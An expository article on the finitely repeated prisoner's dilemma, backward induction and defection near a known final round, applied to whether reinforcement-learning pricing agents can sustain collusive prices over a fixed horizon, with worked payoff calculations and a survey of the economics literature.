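# Collusion Between Learning Agents over a Fixed Horizon: Backward Induction and Defection near the End

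## The repeated game, its payoffs and the agents that play it

In a repeated game, the same players play a simpler game, called the stage game, round after round, and their payoffs add up. Economists use repeated games to explain how parties who would cheat each other in a single encounter can still cooperate over many, and in particular how rival sellers can keep prices high without making an agreement. However, a classical argument called backward induction implies that two rational players will not cooperate in any round if both know which round is the last.

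That argument assumes players who reason through the whole game before they start. Learning agents instead try actions, receive payoffs and adjust their strategies, and they may never reach the strategy that such reasoning would give. Some are people in laboratories, and others are programs that set prices. The practical cases are markets with a closing date, such as the airline ticket market that Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024) model in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*. Every airline on a route knows when the flight leaves, an unsold seat is worth nothing after departure, and the same contest starts again with the next day's flight.

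### The prisoner's dilemma over ten rounds

The usual stage game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R; if both defect, each receives the punishment payoff P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation payoff T and the cooperator receives the sucker payoff S. The dilemma exists when T > R > P > S. For example, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) used T=7, R=5, P=3 and S=1 in the month-long online experiment they report in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

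| Payoff to the player who chooses the row | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 5 | S = 1 |
| Defect | T = 7 | P = 3 |

A player scores 2 more points in a round by defecting, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Both would still prefer mutual cooperation. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, since each player gets T + S = 8 points over two rounds, compared with 10 if both cooperate in each round.

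In the experiment, each pair played ten rounds and knew there would be ten. The number of rounds is the horizon, and one complete play of the game is an episode. Two players who cooperate throughout earn 50 points each, and two who defect throughout earn 30 each. A player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, against someone who cooperates to the end, earns 52, and the other player earns 46. The two-point gain is small compared with the 20 points that separate full cooperation from full defection, but the other player cannot retaliate because no round follows the tenth.

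To compare games with different payoffs, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, rescale them so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. Two numbers then describe the game:

g = (T − P)/(R − P) − 1, the gain from defecting on a cooperator

ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P), the loss from cooperating with a defector

In the example, g = 4/2 − 1 = 1 and ℓ = 2/2 = 1. Mao and colleagues place these values toward the low end of those used in earlier experiments. Low values are associated with more cooperation, so the example is fairly favorable to it. The harder of the two games that Embrey and colleagues gave their subjects has g = 2.5 and ℓ = 2.83.

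Most of what happens near the end of an episode fits one family of strategies. A threshold strategy cooperates until a chosen round m and defects from then on, but switches to defection sooner if either player has defected already. With m = 1 the player always defects. With m = 11 in a ten-round game the player never defects first. The payoffs are easy to work out:

- If both players have the same threshold m, each earns 28 + 2m.
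- If the thresholds differ, the player with the lower threshold m earns 32 + 2m and the other earns 26 + 2m.

Against a partner who will first defect in round 10, a player earns 48 points by first defecting in round 10 and 50 by first defecting in round 9. If the partner will first defect in any round after the first, the best reply is to start defecting one round earlier. Backward induction essentially repeats this step. Late-episode defection is defection in the last rounds after cooperation in the earlier ones. Cooperation is unravelling when the first defection moves to earlier and earlier rounds as players gain experience.

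### Two sellers and their prices

Price competition has the same structure. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) model two firms that each set a high or a low price. The high price is the cooperative action and the low price is defection. A firm that undercuts its rival takes most of the customers, but if both set the low price, both earn less than if they had kept the high one. Cooperation between the firms is collusion because it makes buyers pay a higher price.

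Real sellers have more than two prices to choose from, and two of them serve as landmarks. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, the price at which neither seller gains by moving alone. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, define both for the market that most simulations use, a duopoly in which the cheaper seller gets a larger share of the buyers but not all of them, and in which some buyers go away if prices rise. Seller 1's share is

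q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices, a is the quality of the goods, a₀ the appeal of buying nothing, and μ a measure of how different the two products seem to buyers. The seller's profit is its margin over cost times this share.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the most cited simulation in the field, sets a = 2, a₀ = 0, μ = 0.25 and the unit cost at 1. With those values, and enough stock to serve everyone, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.925. For every thousand potential customers, the formula gives each seller a profit of about 337 if both charge the monopoly price and 222 if both charge the competitive price. If only one cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.47, it earns 367 and its rival earns 117. These payoffs form a prisoner's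 dilemma with g of roughly 0.25 and ℓ of roughly 0.9. The temptation to undercut is somewhat larger than this, because a seller who cuts only to about 1.66 while the rival keeps the monopoly price earns 412.

Calvano and colleagues measure where a pair of sellers ends up between the landmarks with a collusion index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

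The index is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. Sellers who average 280 in the market above have an index of about 0.5.

### Punishment when nobody knows the last round

Suppose the players don't know which round will be the last, but know that after each round the game continues with probability δ. (The arithmetic is the same if the game never ends and players value a point in the next round at δ points now.) Each player can then make cooperation worthwhile for the other by threatening to stop cooperating if the other defects. The harshest such threat is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round.

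Against a grim-trigger player, permanent cooperation is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² and so on, which sums to 5/(1 − δ). Defecting at once brings 7 now and 3 in every later round, or 7 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

5 ≥ 7(1 − δ) + 3δ, that is, if δ ≥ 1/2.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) derives the general condition δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where the ratio equals g/(1 + g). With δ = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and cooperation is worth 50 points while immediate defection is worth 34. The expected length and the reward are the same as in the fixed ten-round game, but there is no round in which a defector can be sure of escaping punishment.

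The punisher would also carry out the threat, because defecting is each player's best reply once both expect defection. For large enough δ, two grim-trigger strategies are therefore best replies to each other after every possible history, which makes them a subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) establishes the same result for a pricing game. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price once δ reaches about 0.4, consistent with the threshold calculated from the profits above, (412 − 337)/(412 − 222) ≈ 0.39. Other strategies can sustain collusion too. By a group of results known as the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

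In the last round of a fixed horizon, δ is effectively zero, so the inequality fails. A defection a few rounds earlier can still be punished, but the later it comes, the fewer rounds remain for punishment.

High prices do not always depend on punishment, however. Calvano and colleagues want to reserve the word collusion for prices supported by a reward-and-punishment scheme, because high prices alone may only show that the sellers have failed to learn their best strategy. Douglas and colleagues simulate sellers that cannot see the rival's price and do not know that a rival exists. With some algorithms the high price still persists, which they call naive collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) switches off learning in trained pricing agents and tests how they respond to a price cut. It finds that the high prices are robust, but the evidence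 that punishment sustains them is not. The cause of high prices matters over a fixed horizon because prices that depend on the threat of punishment should weaken as the end approaches, while prices with some other cause need not.

### What a learning agent adjusts

Within an episode, an agent follows a strategy, or policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The policy can respond to the other player, for instance by matching a price rise. Across episodes, the agent learns by changing its policy. Friedrich and colleagues therefore distinguish two routes to collusion. Agents may raise prices step by step within one episode, using each rise as a signal to the rival, or they may learn over many episodes to charge high prices from the first round.

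A program's policy can reflect thousands of earlier episodes even if the program starts each episode with no record of past prices. But if an agent remembers what a particular rival did in one episode, it can punish a last-round defection in the next, so the relationship continues after the episode ends. Mao and colleagues made such retaliation less likely by keeping players anonymous and randomly assigning new pairs after every ten rounds. The agents in Calvano and colleagues' study play one continuous game without an end, so their collusion does not settle what would happen before a deadline.

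Q-learning is the simplest of the programs. It keeps a table with one number, a Q-value, for each combination of a state (what the agent observes) and an action. The number estimates the payoff of taking that action now and choosing well afterwards. After each round the agent revises one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (payoff + δ × best value in the next state)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is again the weight on the future. In round 9 against a grim-trigger player, cooperating earns 5 and makes it possible to earn 7 in round 10. If the table holds 10 for cooperation, α is 0.1 and δ is 1, the entry moves to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (5 + 7) = 10.2. The last round has no next state, so only its payoff counts. The agent usually picks the action with the highest value, but sometimes picks at random because it has to try an action to learn what it is worth.

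The term for the next state makes collusion possible. A price cut may lead to a state in which both sellers charge low prices, so the table can come to hold a low value for the cut. Nisan and Zerah prove that a broad class of learners without such foresight ends up close to the competitive price in this market. These learners drop any action that has nearly always earned less immediate profit than some alternative.

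DQN (deep Q-network) replaces the table with a neural network that computes the Q-values, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar states. It stores past rounds and repeatedly samples them, adjusting the network's weights to bring its estimates closer to the payoff plus the best later value. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly. The agent plays for a while, compares the total payoff that followed each action with what it had expected, and makes the actions that did better than expected more likely, within a limit on how far one update can move the policy. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) draws the same contrast between estimating the value of what comes next and optimising the total reward over sampled play. In the airline simulations of Friedrich and colleagues, each episode has 20 rounds. A pair of PPO agents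 trains for 1,000 episodes and a pair of DQN agents for 50,000.

An agent observes the round number if its state includes it. Its policy can then treat round 10 differently from round 3 even when the recent prices are identical. Including the round number slows learning, however. With 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, each Q-table used by Calvano and colleagues has 3,375 entries. A counter for 20 rounds would increase that to 67,500, and the agent has to try each of them, preferably many times. An agent without the counter must treat two rounds alike if its state is the same in both, so it cannot single out the last round for defection unless something else in its state indicates the time, such as the number of unsold seats.

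An agent that sees the round number and both players' last moves has enough information to play a threshold strategy with any m, including the m for which it never defects first. It needs to see its own last move to continue a punishment, because if it defected in the previous round, it defects again even if the other player has resumed cooperating. The question is whether two such agents, learning from their payoffs over many episodes, can collude until the end of a fixed horizon or only until shortly before it.

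## The backward induction argument and what it assumes

Two players who know that round 10 is the last can work out what will happen in that round, take that as given when they consider round 9, and continue back to round 1. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1, this reasoning leads them to defect in every round.

### From round 10 back to round 1

Nothing follows round 10, so each player cares only about that round's payoff. Defection yields 2 points more whatever the other player does, so both defect after every history, including nine rounds of unbroken cooperation.

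In round 9, each player therefore expects 3 points from round 10 regardless of what happens now. The totals for the two rounds are:

| Payoff from rounds 9 and 10 | Other cooperates in round 9 | Other defects in round 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in round 9 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Defect in round 9 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

Defection is still better by 2 points in each column, so both players defect in round 9. In round 8, the later rounds are worth 6 points to each player whatever the players do in the current round, and in round 1 they are worth 27. Because this amount is added to every payoff, it never changes the comparison. Both players therefore defect in all ten rounds and earn 30 points each, although they would have earned 50 each by cooperating throughout.

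The argument works for any fixed number of rounds and any stage game with only one Nash equilibrium, not just ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players must play the stage-game equilibrium in the last round whatever happened earlier, so the last round adds the same amount to a player's payoff from every outcome of the round before. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs doesn't change a game's equilibria, so the players must also play the stage-game equilibrium in the second-to-last round, and so on back to round 1. In *ECO2030*, a set of graduate lectures, Osborne (2018) states the general result that if the stage game has a unique equilibrium payoff for each player, every subgame-perfect equilibrium consists of stage-game equilibria, for any finite number of rounds. Two sellers whose one-round pricing game has a single equilibrium would therefore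 charge the competitive price in every round.

Players can also reach this outcome one step at a time, starting from cooperation. Consider a partner who will cooperate until round 10 and defect then, or sooner if the player defects first. The player's total depends on when the player first defects:

| Player first defects in | Total points |
|---|---|
| no round | 46 |
| round 10 | 48 |
| round 9 | 50 |
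| round 8 | 48 |
| round 7 | 46 |
| round 1 | 34 |

Moving the first defection from round 10 to round 9 raises the round 9 payoff from 5 to 7. It doesn't change the round 10 payoff, because the partner was going to defect then anyway. Moving it to round 8 instead gives up a round of mutual cooperation and gains nothing further. If the partner's threshold is any round after round 1, defecting one round before it earns T − R = 2 points more than matching it.

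If two players start with full cooperation and take turns replying in this way, the first defects from round 10 and earns 52, the other defects from round 9 and earns 50, and the first then defects from round 8 and earns 48. Each change benefits the player who makes it, given what the partner is doing, and they can stop only when both defect from round 1. Neither player needs to reason about the other's rationality, so a learner could follow the same path if it noticed a gain of 2 points in about 50 each time.

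### Nash equilibrium and empty threats

Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement than subgame perfection, because it allows a strategy to include threats that the player would not want to carry out, as long as play never reaches the point where the threats apply. A finite game could therefore have cooperative Nash equilibria that backward induction rules out.

The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has no equilibrium in which a player cooperates in any round, and Osborne gives a short proof. Suppose some player does cooperate in an equilibrium, and take the last round in which this happens. That player could defect in that round and in every later one. This gains 2 points at once and loses nothing afterwards, because both players were going to defect in the later rounds for 3 points each, and a defector earns at least 3 whatever the other does. The original strategies were therefore not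 best replies. The proof also covers players who randomise because, as Milchtaich and Weiss (2002) point out in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, there can be no last round in which anyone cooperates with positive probability.

This result concerns only what the players actually do. Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, notes that a Nash strategy can still call for cooperation in situations that never occur. For example, "defect, unless the other player cooperates in each of the first three rounds" is a best reply to a player who always defects. Constant defection is also not the best strategy against every opponent. Against a grim-trigger partner it earns 34 points, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 52.

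The proof works because defectors in the prisoner's dilemma have nothing worse to fear than the equilibrium itself. Economists call the lowest payoff that others can force on a player who replies as well as possible the player's minmax payoff. Here it is 3, exactly what mutual defection pays. In other games, players can push each other below the equilibrium payoff, and then an empty threat can support cooperation. Osborne uses an example with three actions, in which both players face the same payoffs:

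| Payoff to the player who chooses the row | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Play B | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Play C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only equilibrium of the stage game is for both players to play B, and each then gets 2, but a player who chooses C limits the other to at most 1. Suppose that the game lasts four rounds and both players plan to play A twice and then B twice, switching to C from then on if anyone departs from A in the first two rounds. A player who keeps to the plan gets 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10. A player who switches to B in the first round gets at most 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, and one who switches in the second gets at most 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 9. The plan is a Nash equilibrium, although C is a bad choice for the player who has to punish.

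*Nash equilibria of finitely repeated games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1987) proves the general version. If the stage game has an equilibrium that pays every player more than the minmax payoff, then for any outcome that also pays every player more than the minmax, a long enough repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with average payoffs arbitrarily close to that outcome's payoffs.

Pricing games usually meet this condition. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, a seller earns about 222 per thousand potential customers when both charge the competitive price. If the rival sells at cost, the seller can earn at most about 69, by charging about 1.32. Suppose the market lasts 20 rounds and both sellers have enough stock to serve everyone. Both plan to charge the monopoly price for 19 rounds and the competitive price in round 20, and each threatens to sell at cost until the end if the other undercuts.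 In round 19, a seller who keeps to the plan earns 337 and then 222, for a total of 559. A seller who undercuts earns 412 and then at most 69, for a total of at most 481. Undercutting earlier is even worse. The monopoly price can therefore last for 19 of the 20 rounds in a Nash equilibrium.

Friedrich and colleagues argue that a pricing game with a finite horizon has a unique Nash equilibrium, in which the sellers compete throughout. This is true only of subgame-perfect equilibrium. Sellers in any Nash equilibrium do charge the competitive price in the last round. But the next step of the induction also assumes that they would charge it in the last round after someone has undercut, which Nash equilibrium doesn't require. The sellers that Friedrich and colleagues simulate can threaten each other less severely than those in the example above, because only two of their 15 available prices lie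 below the competitive price.

Whether an empty threat matters in practice depends on how the player came to adopt it. A person who reconsiders after each round would probably not carry out a threat to sell at cost if doing so gained them nothing. A learning agent corrects its estimate of an action's value by trying the action, so its policy may include an unprofitable punishment for a situation it has rarely encountered. Exploration should eventually remove such punishments, but a finite amount of training does not guarantee a sensible policy after every history, so subgame perfection is a demanding standard for a learning agent.

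### When the stage game has several equilibria

A threat to punish defection can be credible if the stage game has a good equilibrium and a bad one. The players can agree to end with the good equilibrium if both have cooperated and with the bad one otherwise, and neither player would want to deviate from whichever equilibrium they end with.

Osborne adds a third action, E, to a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, and defecting on a cooperator 4. If both players choose E, each gets ½. If only one does, both get nothing. Mutual defection and mutual E are both equilibria. In a ten-round game, the players can cooperate through round 7 and defect in the last three rounds. If either defects earlier, both play E until the end. From round 7 on, a player who cooperates in that round gets 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 points, and one who defects gets 4 + ½ + ½ + ½ = 5½. These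 strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and if the horizon is longer, still only the last three rounds are uncooperative.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that if each player in a two-player game has two stage-game equilibria with different payoffs, any feasible average payoff above the minmax can be approximated in a subgame-perfect equilibrium when the game is long enough. With more players, the set of possible payoffs must also be rich enough to punish one player without punishing everyone. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found exactly how far the two-payoff condition can be weakened. Some players may have only one equilibrium payoff, provided that others have two. Threats against those others can hold them to actions they would not choose in a single round, and these actions can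 then reward or punish the remaining players. Demeze-Jouatsa later showed by a counterexample that the strategies in Smith's proof were not subgame-perfect, and gave another proof of the same characterisation.

A coarse list of prices can give a simulated market an equilibrium that it would lack with continuous prices. Suppose that the sellers in the market of Calvano and colleagues must choose from 15 prices in steps of about 0.039, starting with 1.428, 1.466 and 1.505. If both charge 1.466, neither gains by moving to another listed price, and each earns about 220. The same holds if both charge 1.505, where each earns about 236. Sellers can therefore credibly threaten to punish undercutting by charging 1.466 instead of 1.505, which lowers each seller's profit by about 16 per round. Over five rounds the loss is about 80, slightly more than the 77 that a seller can gain by undercutting a joint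 price of 1.93. In a 20-round market with this price list, near-monopoly prices through round 15 are part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. So a simulation in which agents collude until shortly before the end doesn't necessarily contradict equilibrium theory, unless the researchers have checked that the simulated game has only one stage-game equilibrium.

### What else the argument takes for granted

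Even when the stage game has only one equilibrium, backward induction needs a last possible round that both players can identify. The argument still works if the game might end sooner. If the game cannot continue past round 10, both players defect in round 10 if they reach it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. Rasmussen contrasts this with a constant chance of stopping, under which the game looks the same after every round, however long it has lasted.

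An infinite horizon doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which R = 2, P = 0 and S = −3, and the probability of another round falls toward one half without ever reaching it. Grim trigger requires a continuation probability of at least (T − R)/(T − P). If T = 4, this threshold is 0.5, which the continuation probability always exceeds, so sufficiently patient players can cooperate. If T = 5, the threshold is 0.6, and the probability eventually falls below it. After that known date, punishment is too weak to deter defection, and backward induction eliminates cooperation in all the earlier rounds too, whether or not the game stops there.

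The players must also be rational and know enough about each other's rationality. To defect in round 10, a player only has to prefer more points to fewer. To be sure that defection is best in round 9, the player has to know that the other will be rational in round 10. In round 8, the player also has to know that the other player has the same knowledge about them. Each earlier round adds another layer of knowledge, so round 1 requires nine. Theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality, which means that the layers continue without end. If only two layers hold, the argument establishes defection only in the last three rounds.

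Small doubts can matter a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that even a slight chance of facing a partner who doesn't always defect could make it rational to cooperate. The size of the chance is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that the partner plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. A player who opens with cooperation, defects after any defection, and in any case defects in round 10 earns 52 against grim trigger and 28 against constant defection. Defecting throughout earns 34 and 30. Opening with cooperation is better if

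28 + 24p > 30 + 4p, that is, if p > 1/10.

With n rounds left, the same calculation gives the condition p > 1/n. A chance of one in ten is enough at the start of this game, but with two rounds left the chance must be greater than one in two. Equilibrium models that include doubt of this kind also allow selfish players to imitate cooperative ones.

Third, the argument requires that the players care only about points. If a player would give up 2 points to avoid the guilt of betraying a cooperative partner, the first step of the induction fails. Milchtaich and Weiss study players whose reluctance to defect grows with each round of cooperation, and find conditions under which they cooperate to the end. The payoffs also have to include everything that depends on how the game is played. A seller who expects to meet the same rival tomorrow, or who might lose a bonus by starting a price war, has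 something at stake after the last round.

The amount at stake at the end can be tiny when prices vary continuously. Benoît and Krishna observe that a standard model of competing producers has a unique equilibrium over any finite number of rounds, but that patient firms with a single penny to split at the end can sustain almost any profitable outcome over enough rounds. This is because a small joint price increase above the competitive level raises profits considerably, while the gain from undercutting it is very small at first.

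In the market of Calvano and colleagues, a small threat can build up quickly. Suppose that a seller that has undercut will lose 0.25 units of profit after round 20, about a thousandth of what it earns in a round. The sellers can then charge 1.50 in round 20, since undercutting that price gains only about 0.23. At 1.50 each earns about 11 more than at the competitive price, and the risk of losing this is enough to support a price of 1.65 in round 19. In round 18 they have about 78 to lose, which exceeds the gain of about 75 from undercutting the monopoly price. The 0.25-unit loss thus supports 18 rounds at the monopoly price. Backward induction without this loss is a good guide to the sellers' behavior only if they can detect very small differences in profit.

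Finally, neither player can commit to a strategy in advance. Simultaneous commitments would not help, because the players would then be choosing a Nash equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defection throughout. But Rasmussen shows that if one player publicly commits to grim trigger before the other chooses a strategy, the second does best to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. The first player then earns 46 and the second 52, both much more than 30. Committing to an earlier threshold would not help the first player, because the second would then defect earlier too.

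### The chain store paradox

Economists accepted the logic of backward induction long before they agreed on whether anyone should follow it. Selten (1974) illustrated the difficulty in *The Chain Store Paradox* with a game in which a chain store has branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to enter the market. If the competitor stays out, it earns 1 and the store earns 5. If it enters, the store can either accommodate it, in which case each earns 2, or fight a price war, in which case both earn nothing.

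In the twentieth town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will accommodate an entrant, and the competitor enters. A fight in the nineteenth town would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All 20 competitors enter and the store earns 40. But the store could plan to fight anyone who enters one of the first 17 towns. If the threat keeps those competitors out, the store earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if it has to fight ten of them, it earns 41.

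Selten could find no fault in the induction, yet he expected well-informed people not to follow it and to use the threat instead. He attributed this to limited rationality. He proposed that people make decisions at three levels (routine, imagination and reasoning) and that a conclusion reached by reasoning doesn't automatically decide what they do. A person might understand the proof and still trust a judgment formed by imagining how the competitors would react to a few price wars.

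Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, also calculated backward from the end of the game, but in his view each player should assign a probability to every later choice and then solve an ordinary decision problem. A competitor with these payoffs should enter only if it thinks the chance of a price war is below one half. After watching the store fight several earlier entrants, it might reasonably think the chance is higher.

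The economist Ariel Rubinstein argued instead that people see even a short game with a known end as if it would go on indefinitely. Benoît and Krishna found this hard to accept for players who are otherwise rational, and objected that an infinite game gives no particular reason for cooperation to collapse near the end. This objection is fair, because an explanation of early cooperation should also account for late-episode defection.

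### What to believe after an impossible move

Suppose the store has already fought four entrants. According to the induction, it will accommodate the fifth, but it should also have accommodated the first four. The fifth entrant has to predict the behavior of an opponent that has repeatedly done what the theory rules out. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player faces the same problem in round 2 if the other player cooperated in round 1.

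*Backward induction in games* (Rabinowicz, 2000) names Philip Reny, Ken Binmore, Cristina Bicchieri, and Philip Pettit with Robert Sugden among the critics who, from the late 1980s, called the assumptions behind backward induction implausible or even incoherent. Pettit and Sugden argued in 1989 that players who believe in each other's rationality at the start cannot assume that this belief would survive an act of cooperation. Without that assumption, they cannot work out what would happen after cooperating, so they cannot complete the induction. This objection removes the proof that cooperation is irrational but does not show that cooperation is rational.

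Reny objected that in many games common knowledge of rationality cannot hold at every point, since some points can be reached only if somebody has acted irrationally. Binmore focused on how players should interpret irrational moves. One traditional defence of backward induction, which also goes back to Selten, treats each unexpected move as an isolated slip that does not help predict future behavior. After nine rounds of mutual cooperation, a player who accepts this defence must believe that the other made nine separate slips, all in the same direction. A more natural conclusion is that the other player is following a different strategy.

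In the best-known answer, Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that if rationality is common knowledge at the start of a game in which players move one at a time, the players will reach the backward induction outcome. In the chain store game, this means that the store never fights. His theorem doesn't require players to remain confident in each other's rationality after a price war, because no price war occurs under its assumptions. On this view, the critics' examples describe situations in which rationality was not common knowledge at the start.

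The critics can reply that a rational choice depends on what would happen if one chose differently. To choose between accommodating and fighting, the store must know how later competitors would respond to a fight. Aumann's definition of rationality applies to choices at every point of the game, including points the players never reach, and his critics think this assumes the disputed answer. The induction does work if every player would continue to expect rational play whatever had happened before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this as even less realistic than the original assumption about layers of knowledge.

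Some critics go further and call the theory self-defeating. If a rational player can make the other doubt her rationality by cooperating, cooperation may benefit her. In the ten-round game, cooperating in round 1 against a defector loses her 2 points, and one extra round of mutual cooperation later would make up for them. Defenders have a good answer, which is that if opening with cooperation is a trick that works, a rational player might use it, so the move is no longer evidence of irrationality. The other player should then see through it and defect. But if the other player will defect, the trick doesn't work, and cooperation again looks irrational.

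Breaking the circle requires further assumptions about what the players would believe after a surprise. Rabinowicz's *Grappling With the Centipede* defends backward induction for a limited class of games, in which the recommended move always ends the game. That class excludes the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because play continues after a defection. The Nash equilibrium result for the repeated prisoner's dilemma doesn't settle whether rational players defect from the start either, because it assumes that each player correctly foresees the other's whole strategy, including the response to a surprise. Two rational players without that foresight will certainly defect in round 10, but whether they defect in round 1 depends on beliefs that rationality alone doesn't determine.

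## Equilibrium models in which cooperation lasts until near the end

Economists have weakened the assumptions behind backward induction one at a time to see how much cooperation each change restores. Some models let a player doubt whether the other is rational. Other models let players ignore small gains, or limit the strategies players can carry out. In several of these models, players still defect near the end, but this no longer leads them to defect from round 1.

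### A small chance of a cooperative partner

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) model a game between two players, Row and Column, in which Column is unsure what type of player Row is. With a small probability p, Row can only play tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Otherwise, Row tries to get as many points as possible. They use sequential equilibrium, in which each player's plan is optimal from every point onward, given beliefs that the player updates from what has happened so far.

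Suppose an ordinary Row has behaved like tit-for-tat so far and n rounds remain. If she defects while Column cooperates, Column learns that she is ordinary. Backward induction then applies, and both players defect in every later round. With payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1, she gets at most 7 points now and 3 in each later round, which is 4 points more than she would get from mutual defection in all n rounds.

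If she cooperates, Column still can't tell what she is. Kreps and colleagues work out a lower limit on the value of this by looking at Column first. He could cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. That would earn him 2 points per round above mutual defection if Row plays tit-for-tat, and would cost him at most 2 points if she is ordinary, so in equilibrium he must expect at least about 2pn points above mutual defection. Row can get within 6 points of whatever Column earns simply by playing tit-for-tat, because she is never more than one unanswered defection behind. After an allowance for the least favorable histories, cooperating is worth at least 2p(n − 2) − 12 points to her above mutual defection. This is more than 4 if

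n > 2 + 8/p.

When more rounds than this remain, an ordinary Row always imitates tit-for-tat. Both kinds of Row then behave alike, so Column learns nothing from her cooperation and p does not change. He also has little reason to exploit her early, because defecting once and then returning to cooperation earns him 7 + 1 = 8 points over two rounds instead of 10.

Some equilibria contain scattered early defections, but the maximum number of rounds with any defection depends on p, not on the horizon. If we exclude equilibria where switching to another equilibrium would help one player without harming the other, nobody defects while more than 3 + 8/p rounds remain. For p = 1/10 that is 83 rounds, so players in a 1,000-round game cooperate for at least the first 917.

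The formula is useless for a ten-round game. Even if Column were certain that Row plays tit-for-tat, it would give a bound of 11 rounds, although Column would defect only in round 10. Kreps and colleagues also note that the bound is loose for similar payoffs, and describe play near the end as very complex.

The end of the game is easier to work out if the unusual Row plays grim trigger, because any defection then ends cooperation permanently. With p = 0.3 and the payoffs above, the ten-round game has the following equilibrium. The probabilities apply as long as nobody has defected.

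| Round | Column's belief that Row plays grim trigger | Chance that an ordinary Row cooperates | Chance that Column cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 4/7 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If an ordinary Row always cooperated in round 7, Column would start round 8 still believing with probability 0.3 that she is not ordinary. With three rounds left, that is too low to make cooperation worthwhile, so he would defect, and Row would do better to defect first. If she sometimes defects in round 7, her cooperation is evidence that she is not ordinary. It raises Column's belief to 0.43, and he is then willing to cooperate in round 8 half of the time. The probability that an ordinary Row still has a cooperating partner is 4/7 after round 7 and 1/7 after round 8.

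A longer horizon only adds rounds at the start in which cooperation is certain, so with p = 0.3 defection can occur only in the last 4 rounds. Halving p lengthens this endgame by about two rounds. The same calculation gives the last 7 rounds for p = 0.1 and the last 14 for p = 0.01, whereas the general formula for tit-for-tat allows up to 803 rounds for p = 0.01.

Kreps and colleagues show that the result still holds if Column knows Row is ordinary but Row isn't sure that he knows. Row imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because he profits from her cooperation. The result also extends to further layers of uncertainty about what the other player knows. Cooperation requires only that the players lack common knowledge that Row is not a tit-for-tat player.

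But the doubt has to be of what they call the "right kind". Suppose one player might enjoy mutual cooperation, and everyone knows the other is ordinary. The ordinary player will certainly defect in round 10. Even someone who enjoys mutual cooperation would rather defect than be exploited, so both defect, and the induction runs back to round 1 as before. If both players might enjoy mutual cooperation, there is an equilibrium with cooperation until the last few rounds, but there is also one with defection throughout, and which one occurs depends on what the players expect of each other. If the doubt is instead about whether a player is playing tit-for-tat, the long phase of cooperation occurs in every equilibrium.

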